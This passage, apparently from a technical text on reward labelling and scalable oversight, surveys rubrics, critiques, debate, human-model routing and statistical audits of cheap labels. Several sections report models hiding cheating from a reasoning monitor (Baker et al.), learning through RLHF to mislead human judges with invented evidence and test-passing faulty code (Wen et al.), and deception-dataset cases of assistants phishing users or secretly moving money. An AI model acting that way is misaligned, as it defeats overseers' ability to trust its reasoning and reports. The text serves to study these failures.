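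In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train a model to check solutions step by step without scoring the steps separately. The model reads a solution, writes a verdict on each step and then on the result, and earns a reward only if the final verdict is right. If checking the steps helps it judge the result, training should improve the checks too. A model with 4 billion parameters did well on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in solutions, after training on only 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong. The method builds on an accidental finding by Uesato's team that a model can learn to check steps from outcome labels.

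All of these methods need a known answer for training, but a written mathematical proof has none, because the reasoning is itself the answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematics, to help get step labels for proofs, and trains a model on them to read ordinary written proofs. For a business plan or a medical assessment, which has neither a known answer nor a formal language, people still have to label the steps. Their labels can add most where an outcome label would be slow and unreliable. Uesato and colleagues reach a similar rule, which is to use outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists and label the process where it doesn't.

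### When the reasoning is written for the judge

Rewarding a model's written reasoning can make it less useful as evidence of whether the model is cheating or relying on a bad source. If training penalises reasoning that reveals cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may only stop revealing it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model when a second model found signs of cheating in the first model's reasoning about programming tasks. With enough training, the first model kept cheating but stopped writing that it intended to.

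*DeepSeek-R1* shows how developers can limit this pressure and why they may accept some of it. The helpfulness reward depended only on the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but the harmlessness reward covered the reasoning too. The early model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so another reward measured the share of words in the right language. This reward made the text easier to read but the model slightly less accurate.

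Even without such rewards, a written chain of reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. As a partial safeguard, Reppert and colleagues suggest using one call to the model to produce the reasoning and a second call to answer from that text, without access to anything else that would let it solve the task directly. The reasoning must then have contributed to the answer. Someone who wants both readable and honest steps can also leave part of the reasoning out of the reward and use that part only for monitoring.

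### Marking against a rubric

Many answers have no steps worth labelling. What matters in a reply to a patient is whether it contains the right facts and warnings, and an expert can list these in advance. Each criterion gets a number of points, negative for things the answer should not do. A person or a model then decides whether the answer meets each one. With wᵢ for the points and mᵢ equal to 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if not, the score is

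$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

The denominator is the highest possible total. Here is an invented rubric for grading answers to someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure and asks whether they can use ibuprofen, with the marks for one answer.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 8 | Yes | 8 |
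| Asks which tablets the person takes | 5 | No | 0 |
| Suggests checking with a pharmacist or doctor | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Names another painkiller to ask about | 3 | No | 0 |
| States that ibuprofen is safe for everyone | −8 | No | 0 |

The answer gets 12 of 20 points, or 60%. The expert has to think about the question only once. In training like DeepSeek's, a model could use the same rubric to mark all 16 answers to a question, and 16 new ones each time the question comes up again. The expert's time per judgment falls with every use, whereas a comparison between two particular answers can't be reused to judge new ones.

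OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies this to 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 doctors wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 different criteria, about ten per conversation. The language model GPT-4.1 grades the answers. The researchers compared its verdicts on a set of common criteria with those of doctors, using F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly awarded criteria and is 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, averaged over met and unmet criteria. Doctors also disagreed with one another, and the model matched their verdicts better than the average doctor did in five of the seven subject areas.

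*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, uses much longer rubrics for a slower task. An AI system has to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper from scratch, and an expert might need tens of hours to grade one attempt. The researchers worked with the authors of 20 papers to write a rubric for each. Each rubric is a tree that divides broad requirements, such as reproducing one experiment, into smaller ones until a grader can answer yes or no. The 20 trees end in 8,316 of these yes-or-no requirements, about 416 per paper. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's, so one failed requirement only lowers the total, whereas under Ought's weakest-link rule it would have failed the whole attempt. The best automatic grader, based on the model o3-mini, reached an F1 of 0.83 against human graders and cost about $66 per paper.

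Both projects used rubrics to test models, whereas Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model in *Rubrics as Rewards*. To save expert time, they had a language model write a rubric for each medical or science question from a reference answer. A second model marked the trained model's answers against the rubric, and reinforcement learning used the marks as rewards. On HealthBench, the best version scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a grader's single overall rating. HealthBench is itself marked with rubrics, which may favour a model trained on them. The result also depends on good reference answers, so some expert work is still needed to produce them.

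### What the criteria miss

A rubric can reward only what its author thought of. An answer to the ibuprofen question could meet all four positive criteria, recommend ten times the safe dose and still score 100%, because no criterion mentions the dose. Such an answer may be rare when the rubric is used only for testing, but training on the score raises the risk of getting one. Experts can look for these gaps by reading high-scoring answers from the latest model and adding criteria for the faults they find. An ordinary reward model needs the same repeated labelling, but a new criterion can apply to every later answer.

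A model can also learn to meet the criteria in a rubric without giving better answers. If many rubrics award points for suggesting a doctor, the model may suggest one in every reply, even for a paper cut. Long answers have an advantage because each extra sentence may meet another criterion and few criteria penalise length. Deducting points for irrelevant advice helps a little. Scoring answers with a separate rubric that the model never trains on can show whether they are improving or only matching the training rubric more closely.

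Adding points together can hide serious faults. Suppose a second answer meets all four positive criteria but also states that ibuprofen is safe for everyone. It scores (20 − 8)/20, or 60%, the same as the harmless but incomplete answer in the table. An expert who would never accept that statement should make its absence a condition for earning any points, instead of deducting points for it. But too many such conditions would bring back the problem with long arguments, where one grading mistake rejects a good answer.

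Some qualities of an answer can only be judged by looking at the whole. Ten measures in a public health plan may each be sensible but together cost twice the budget. An essay can contain every required point in an order that makes no sense. "The answer is coherent" can be a criterion, but marking it takes the same overall judgment that the rubric was meant to replace. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the grader did best when it read the criteria and gave a single overall mark, instead of marking each criterion separately and having a formula add up the marks. An overall mark can reflect qualities that no criterion covers, but it makes it harder to see why an answer got its score. For a long plan or report, someone still has to read some of the answers in full.

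## Giving the human judge help from models

Even when a person has to judge an answer as a whole, models can do part of the work. One model can write a critique that points out possible flaws, or two models can debate the answer while the person judges. A team can also assign some cases or subtasks to a model and the rest to people.

Critiques help when a reported flaw is much quicker to check than to find. Debate helps when the debaters have evidence or skills that the judge lacks, and the judge can check their claims. Dividing the work between people and the model helps when people are more accurate than the model on the cases they receive, so the team needs a way to identify those cases.

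### Critiques of summaries and code

OpenAI first tried critiques on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) collected over 6,000 questions about more than 2,000 stories and articles. Each question asked for a summary of one aspect of the text, such as the setting. People also wrote critiques of a model's answers, and the model learned to imitate these critiques. In one example, an answer placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game.

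The researchers then asked labellers to find flaws in summaries. Labellers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who did not. In summaries that people had written to be misleading, labellers with critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often.

The model found most of these flaws. For every ten flaws that unaided labellers found, labellers with help reported about 15, ten from the model's critiques and five of their own. They may have noticed some of the model's ten themselves, or searched less carefully because they had help.

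A model may also recognise a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. The judge then has to take the model's warning on trust, because there is no specific objection to check. Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could estimate the probability that an answer contained a flaw with how well it could write a valid critique. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities was closing.

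Critics also report flaws that do not exist. The 2022 model wrote a critique whenever the researchers asked for one, even if the summary was perfect, so they also trained it to estimate whether a critique was valid. Suppose 20 of 100 answers have a serious flaw. A critic finds 16 of these flaws but also reports a nonexistent flaw in 20 of the 80 sound answers, so only 16 of its 36 reports are correct. A judge who takes five minutes to check each report needs three hours, compared with 500 hours to check all 100 answers in full at five hours each. The judge still misses the four flaws the critic didn't find, and a judge who believes every report will reject 20 sound answers.

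In 2024, OpenAI applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cite both OpenAI studies as evidence that critiques help people find flaws, but warn that critics can invent problems.

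### Why a judge might learn from a debate

In a typical debate, two models each argue for their own answer and respond to each other for a fixed number of rounds. The judge sometimes asks them questions, then picks a winner. In training, the winner would receive the reward.

A judge who reads a single persuasive argument has to notice what it omits without help. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point out the argument's weakest step, so the judge can concentrate on checking it. The hope is that defending a falsehood consistently is harder than exposing one, but the opponent may not be able to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

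The results with human judges are mixed. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired professional writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about short stories. One question was whether an alien ship's main concern was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its master or to bounty hunters. The writer arguing for bounty hunters claimed that they typically want their captives unharmed, although the story never mentions bounty hunters.

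The judges were 16 freelancers, the better-performing half of a pilot group. They had up to five minutes per judgment and could look at the story. They chose the right answer 72.2% of the time with arguments, counter-arguments and quotations, and 74.8% of the time with the quotations alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments to discourage guessing, judges abstained more often, but the arguments still did not help.

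In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) obtained a better result with claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Half of the 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, and half were sceptical of it. Judges first gave their own verdict on a claim. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, both with access to relevant sources, then argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds. The judges could question them before deciding again.

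Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned verdict, which was wrong half the time, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges who started with the right verdict and faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one, only 49% kept their verdict.

Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear only for judges who accepted the consensus. For the sceptics it was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Rahman's team also had models judge the claims. A model with no special instructions was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as the human judges. Models given a profile imitating a particular person's background and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

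### Debate as a source of reward labels

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a weak judge could use debate to label the work of a stronger model. All the participants were models. A proposer solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defended its solution. A critic then said whether it agreed and argued for its view. A weaker model read the exchange and decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers could check these verdicts with test programs and answer keys.

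In three of five pairings of models, debate gave better labels than hearing the proposer alone, raising F1 by 7 to 16 points. F1 was averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, so that a judge who accepts everything scores badly. Judges also accepted incorrect solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, accepting an incorrect solution is more harmful than rejecting a correct one, because it rewards the model for a wrong answer.

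Debate made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also did less checking of its own once it had a critic's opinion to read. In one pairing, the judge did its own checking in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31% with one.

Most teams could probably skip the later rounds. The critic's opening message produced the whole improvement, and in the three successful pairings the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. A single independent critique would therefore be a cheaper way to get these labels. Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on the labels, so they could not test whether longer debates would help in training or whether a model would learn to mislead the judge.

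### What separates the null result from the gains

The three studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Parrish and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Elasky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who argues | Professional writers | Two copies of GPT-4o | A strong model as proposer and critic |
| Who judges | People | People | A weaker model |
| What the judge has without a debate | The story for a few minutes, and quotations | Their own knowledge and beliefs | The full problem and the solution |
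| What the researchers compare debate with | Quotations without arguments | One model defending an assigned verdict | The proposer defending its own solution |

The judges in the reading study already had the evidence. The same team had found in an earlier experiment that quotations improved accuracy, so the quotations may have provided most of the help a debate could give. In the COVID-19 study, the debaters brought in sources the judges had not seen. Part of the 6.9-point gain may therefore come from having evidence at all, rather than from hearing two sides.

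The consultant also had sources, but it is a weak baseline for debate because it had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Elasky's team avoided this by letting the proposer argue for its own solution, and debate still did better in three pairings. The gain came from a critic that was better than the judge at checking solutions, not from access to hidden evidence, since the judges could see the whole problem.

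A team considering debate should therefore first measure how well the critic and the unaided judge each tell good answers from bad ones. Debate is unlikely to be worthwhile unless the critic is better at this than the judge, and even then the team has to find out whether its judges check the critic's claims. None of the three studies used tasks that take hours, and the only one that involved labelling a stronger model's work had no human judges.

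### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

A model that judges well enough can decide the easy cases without people. In routing by confidence, the team accepts the model's verdict when its confidence is above a set threshold and sends all other cases to people.

Suppose a model judges 1,000 answers and a careful human verdict takes five hours. A sample of gold labels gives the following picture:

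| Model's confidence | Answers | Model's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 600 | 95% | 85% |
| 70% to 90% | 200 | 85% | 80% |
| Below 70% | 200 | 60% | 75% |

On its own, the model is right 86% of the time. With a threshold of 70%, people judge 200 answers in 1,000 hours, and overall accuracy is

$$0.6 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 85\% + 0.2 \times 75\% = 89\%$$

A threshold of 90% doubles the human judging time to 2,000 hours but lowers accuracy to 88%, because people are less accurate than the model in the middle group. If people judge everything, the work takes 5,000 hours and accuracy falls to 82%.

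Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind achieved this kind of gain with real judgments. Their model searched the web to check whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. It rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid ratings that matched the most common one. On 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of paid participants.

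With a threshold of 62%, people judged only 280 sentences. They were right on 71.3% of these and the model on 60.5%, so combining the two raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Participants gave about 25 ratings an hour and each sentence received 5.5 on average, so this took roughly 61 hours of work instead of 419. The saving may be smaller if doubtful sentences take longer to judge. The researchers also picked the threshold using the same sentences on which they report the result, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

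### Two attempts on more varied tasks

The gain nearly disappeared when *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on a wider range of questions. Its 1,886 items covered specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered all of them, and 420 paid participants supplied the human answers. The researchers left out one set that was too easy for the model and tested routing on 952 items.

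The model was right on 68.9% of these and a majority vote of people on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of about four items, which is too small to rule out chance. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, so perfect routing would have reached 77.8%. But the model's confidence poorly predicted which items these were. On the deception tasks, it separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

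A larger study chose tasks on which people and models were more evenly matched. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents, deceptive behaviour, bias and cultural knowledge. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet. If each item had gone to whichever of the two was more likely to judge it correctly, with no routing mistakes, accuracy would have been 78.0%.

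People's mistakes overlapped less with Sonnet's or Gemini's than the two models' mistakes overlapped with each other, so a second opinion from a person was potentially more useful than one from another model. But none of the routing methods reliably found the cases where the human opinion was better. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human-model pairings, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the people or the model alone, even though the researchers counted only the best routing rule for each combination.

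Routing by subject may work better than routing by confidence for some tasks. In one of Xu's deception datasets, people noticed assistants that steered a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the model flagged suspicious links. In tests by Shi's team, a router that used the content of the question caught more of the model's errors than one based on how consistently the model answered, but it also replaced more of the model's correct answers with wrong human ones.

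### Subtasks that no longer contain the question

Xu and colleagues also tried dividing up single questions. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and flagged those where its confidence was below 80%. People answered the flagged subtasks, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined everything into a final answer. The researchers used this method only on questions where the model had been least confident. The table compares it with people and the model working alone.

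| Task | Test items | People alone | Model alone | Divided into subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts found by web search | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| Questions about long stories | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Deception, three datasets | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% |

The samples are tiny, so only the largest differences are meaningful. This division of labour worked best on questions that require several separate facts, since people could look up the one the model was missing. On long stories, the model flagged only 0.5% of subtasks, so the improvement there did not come from human answers, and the final accuracy was the same as the model's.

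The method got every deception item wrong. Participants working without help had answered whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In one conversation, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, and the model produced ten subtasks about gardening. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None of these subtasks was about suspicious behaviour, so even correct answers to all of them could not show whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious.

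Ought's isolated workers had a milder form of this problem. Here, even the worker who combined the pieces lost track of the question. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model state the overall aim and explain how each subtask served it. With this version, people's accuracy over all tasks rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe plans by AI agents that they recognised fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

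### When the person copies the model

If the human judge simply adopts the model's verdict, the label is only the model's opinion, and paying the judge has added no information. A reward model trained on such labels learns the model's mistakes. The labels also look more trustworthy than they are, because a person has approved them.

Shi and colleagues measured how much independent judgment was left when people had help. In one condition, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy barely changed overall, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but the average hides two opposite effects. It depends on the model's accuracy, a, and on how often people are right when the model is right (q₁) and when it is wrong (q₀):

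$$\text{people's accuracy} = a\,q_1 + (1-a)\,q_0$$

Seeing Sonnet's suggestions raised q₁ by 7.3 points but lowered q₀ from 36.7% to 20.6%. Unaided people correctly judged 127 of the about 347 items per 1,000 that Sonnet got wrong, while people who saw its suggestions correctly judged only about 71. Dividing questions into subtasks with Gemini's help similarly lowered q₀ from 36.2% to 21.8%, even though people's overall accuracy went up.

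The researchers tried to discourage copying by showing the three answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence, but this did not work well. On one deception dataset, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% of the people who chose from the list picked the right one. Some of the harm may come from weaker help rather than copying, because the assistants could not search the web, while the models used for comparison on factual questions could. The way the study assigned people to conditions also cannot prove cause and effect.

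Xu's study found the same tendency when people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure of. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, and they still adopted one of the suggestions 61% of the time. Dividing up the questions did not produce this pattern. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to participants not seeing the model's answers, but they describe those answers as being on the screen, so the explanation is doubtful.

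### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

The most promising remedy is to show people the evidence a model gathers but not its conclusion. Jain and colleagues compared ten forms of help with checking facts. Explanations, confidence scores and verdicts led people to trust the model too much. Search results and selected quotations helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help on the doubtful sentences, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. If the model judged the same share of sentences as before, people must have been right on about 85% of the sentences they judged, up from 71%.

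This fits the reading study, where quotations helped but arguments did not. It may be harder to do for a research plan or a long essay, because choosing which passages to show already involves judging what matters. Shi and colleagues suggest another safeguard, asking people for their own verdict before they see any advice. They did not test it, and it would save less time because people would have to judge the whole task first.

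Neither safeguard helps with cases that never reach a person. In one of Xu's deception datasets, the model was wrong about 40% of the time while remaining confident, so a confidence threshold would have let most of those errors through. A team can catch some of these errors by also sending people a random sample of the model's confident answers.

The right amount of help can change as people gain experience. In Jain's study, even search results and quotations stopped improving accuracy once participants had practised the task, and help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A team that tests its interface on new labellers should repeat the test with the same people a few weeks later.

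## Testing whether the cheaper labels can be trusted

A team that has found a cheaper way to label still has to find out how often the labels are wrong. The only way is to pay for slow judgments on some of the same tasks and compare them with the labels.

### Auditing a random sample

The team picks answers at random from those it has already labelled cheaply. Careful judges then label them again without seeing the cheap verdicts. If the two verdicts differ on a share e of n answers, the 95% interval for the error rate is about

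$$e \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

If 5% of the cheaper labels are wrong when checked against 400 gold labels, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 7%. At five hours per gold label, the audit takes 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year. Halving the margin of error, which is about two points here, takes four times as many gold labels.

A team that only wants to rule out a bad method can start with a smaller sample. A method with a 5% error rate would get 59 random cases in a row right less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If the first 59 cheap labels all match the gold labels, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. The check takes 295 hours, but if even one label doesn't match, the team needs a larger sample.

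A judge can have a low overall error rate and still miss every bad answer. If 360 of the 400 answers are good, a judge who accepts everything is wrong only 10% of the time. An audit should report separately how many bad answers the judge accepts and how many good ones the judge rejects. Accepting bad answers does more harm in reinforcement learning, but it is also harder to measure because the sample contains few of them. If the judge accepts 12 of the 40 bad answers, the rate is 30%, plus or minus 14 points. To narrow that margin, the team can add gold labels for answers that look doubtful, as long as it gives them less weight when it calculates averages for the whole pool.

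High agreement with gold labels also doesn't guarantee that a judge will rank models correctly. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge who agrees with the gold labels on 95% of answers can still put a model's score five points too high or too low. Two models therefore have to differ by more than ten points before their ranking is guaranteed to be correct. In an extreme case, a judge marks yes-or-no questions by its own answers, and every model it marks is right wherever the judge is right. The models then lose points only for correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong, so the best model comes last. The ranking was also badly distorted in a realistic test, in which Llama-3 70B, with 79% accuracy on MMLU, judged ten leading models.

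Gold labels can be wrong too. The experts in the GDPval study agreed only 71% of the time. A team should have two careful judges label part of the sample independently. If the judges disagree on 20% of cases, a 20% mismatch between cheap and gold labels doesn't show that the cheap labels are worse than the gold ones.

### Correcting the average

The same gold sample can correct a score based on cheap labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average of all the cheap labels and add the average gap between gold and cheap labels on the gold sample. If f is a cheap label and y a gold one, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject, the corrected rate is

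$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

Suppose cheap labels accept 80% of 10,000 answers. On 200 gold cases, they wrongly accept 12% and wrongly reject 2%, so they are ten points too generous and the corrected rate is 70%. Its standard error combines the uncertainty of the gap with that of the cheap average:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.13}{200} + \frac{0.16}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.026$$

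Here 0.13 is the variance of the gap and 0.16 is the variance of the cheap labels. The 200 gold labels alone would give a standard error of 3.2 points instead of 2.6, and the team would need about 315 gold labels to match the precision of the corrected estimate. The correction therefore saves about 115 gold labels, or 575 hours. Without it, the team would have reported 80%, which is ten points too high, with a margin of less than one point.

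This corrects the average but not the individual labels, because the team knows that about 1,200 of the 10,000 answers were wrongly accepted but not which ones. A reward model trained on the labels will still learn the errors in them. The correction is useful for measuring how good a model is and whether training has improved it.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gold cases have to come from the same population as the rest. If experts label only the cases they find easy, the measured gap between their labels and the automatic judge's will be too small. The team also can't use the same gold labels to train the judge and to correct it, because the judge will make fewer mistakes on cases it has already seen. If there are too few gold labels for two separate sets, the team can divide them into, say, five groups and train five judges,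 each on four of the groups. Each judge then labels only the group it wasn't trained on.

Very poor cheap labels make the basic correction worse than using the gold labels alone. If a coin toss decided each of the 10,000 labels, the corrected estimate in the example would have a standard error of 4.8 points. A tuned version avoids this by giving the cheap labels a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y}_{\text{gold sample}} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{all}} - \bar{f}_{\text{gold sample}}\right)$$

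A weight of 1 gives the basic correction and 0 ignores the cheap labels. The best weight depends on how closely cheap and gold labels vary together. In the example it is about 0.74, which reduces the standard error to 2.5 points and makes the 200 gold labels as informative as about 345. With very few gold labels, even the tuned version can be less accurate than using the gold labels alone, because the team has too little data to estimate the weight. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data that with 20 gold labels, the tuned version helps only if the correlation between cheap and gold labels is above about 0.24.

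More cheap labels would hardly help. With an unlimited number, the 200 gold labels would be worth

$$\frac{200}{1-\rho^2} = 350$$

where ρ is the correlation between cheap and gold labels, about 0.65 in this case. Dorner and colleagues prove a stricter limit for yes-or-no scores when the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model being judged. No unbiased correction can then save more than half of the gold labels. In their experiments, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit also applies to people, such as crowdworkers standing in for experts. A team that wants to train a model beyond its labellers' abilities can therefore cut a 2,000-hour audit to 1,000 hours at best.

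The team can work out in advance how many gold labels it needs, using the formulas and software from *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). In the example, a margin of two points would require about 2,000 gold labels if the team used only those, or about 1,500 with the basic correction.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a different correction, based on the judge's two error rates. If the judge accepts a share q₁ of good answers and rejects a share q₀ of bad ones, and accepts a share p of all answers, the true share of good answers is

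$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, the judge accepts 68 of every 70 good answers and rejects 18 of every 30 bad ones, which again gives 70%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same two rates in a statistical test that limits the risk of a false positive. A team could measure the rates once and reuse them for other models, but this is safe only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every model's answers.

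### Sandwiching

An audit measures how accurate the labels are on one task, where experts can still check them. A team that plans to train a model beyond its own expertise also wants to know whether its labelling method works for judges who know less than the model. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test for this, known as sandwiching, which uses a model that is better at a task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get good results from the model using only the method under test, and the experts then check the results.

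The test needs four scores. Suppose non-experts are right 60% of the time, the model 70%, the two together 76% and experts 90%. The non-experts have gained 16 points, but they could have gained 10 of those by copying the model. Only the other 6 are evidence that the method adds anything, and the assisted non-experts still score 14 points below the experts.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes an early test. Participants answered exam questions from MMLU and questions about stories that normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but which they could look at for only five. They could discuss each question with a chatbot. Researchers scored the answers using answer keys instead of experts. The chatbot alone did much better than unaided participants, and participants with the chatbot did substantially better than either, though not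 as well as experts in other studies. Participants learned to break difficult questions into simpler ones and to test the chatbot's claims. But the chatbot sometimes agreed with them too readily, and they accepted false claims that sounded plausible and confident, which left them very sure of some wrong answers.

Newer experiments with the same basic design have had mixed results. Debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19, but seeing a model's suggestions did not help the participants in Shi's study. Elasky and colleagues replaced the non-experts with a weak model, which makes the test much cheaper but leaves out the ways people misjudge arguments.

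Bowman's participants judged answers but did not train the chatbot, and Elasky's team did not train a model on its labels either. These experiments therefore test how well a judge copes with a model that has not yet learned from that judge's mistakes.

### Measuring again after training

Reinforcement learning also rewards mistakes the judge misses, so mistakes may be more convincing after training than they were in the original audit.

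Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect on people. One model answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. Another wrote programs. The researchers trained both with reinforcement learning and had people judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Each task had 250 questions. The 35 people judging the reading answers had three minutes for each one, and the ten students judging the programs had ten minutes and could run tests. For gold labels, the researchers used the verdicts of several readers who had no time limit, and an average of 34 tests per program.

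The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on users' choices between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated the way people checked programs. People wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests.

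| | Reading, verdicts on arguments | Reading, chatbot preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Human verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely improved. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. People also spent about as much time judging the trained models' answers as the original models' answers. When the researchers trained models on the gold labels instead, the answers became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

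The trained reading model gave more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Faulty programs from the original programming model typically failed the first test a person wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the person's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so people relied more on the tests.

The models had only seven billion parameters, and three minutes is very little time for a passage of that length. The size of the effect may differ with stronger models and more careful judges. But the effect occurred even with careful training labels. The people whose verdicts trained the first reading reward model had no time limit, and approval of wrong answers still rose by 24 points. An audit by people working under the same time limits would have shown all three models improving.

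A team can't replace a new audit with the judge's old error rates, because those rates can change after training. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 40% of bad answers. Suppose that after training it accepts 60% of them, while the true share of good answers is still 70%. The judge's overall acceptance rate rises from 80% to 86%, and the formula with the old error rates gives an estimate of about 80% good answers. The team would wrongly conclude that the model had improved by ten points.

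Error rates can differ this much between models even without such training. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge and one set of error rates for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded a Gemma lead. The judge was much worse at recognising Gemma's mistakes than Qwen's. The tuned correction, which used separate gold labels for each model, put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, which is far too much. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor or the rates differ.

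Changing an automatic judge also calls for a new audit. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested several judges on 120 labelled episodes of AI agents' work. A stronger judge became stricter when it also received the policy document, but no better at telling good work from bad. The document made no difference to a weaker judge.

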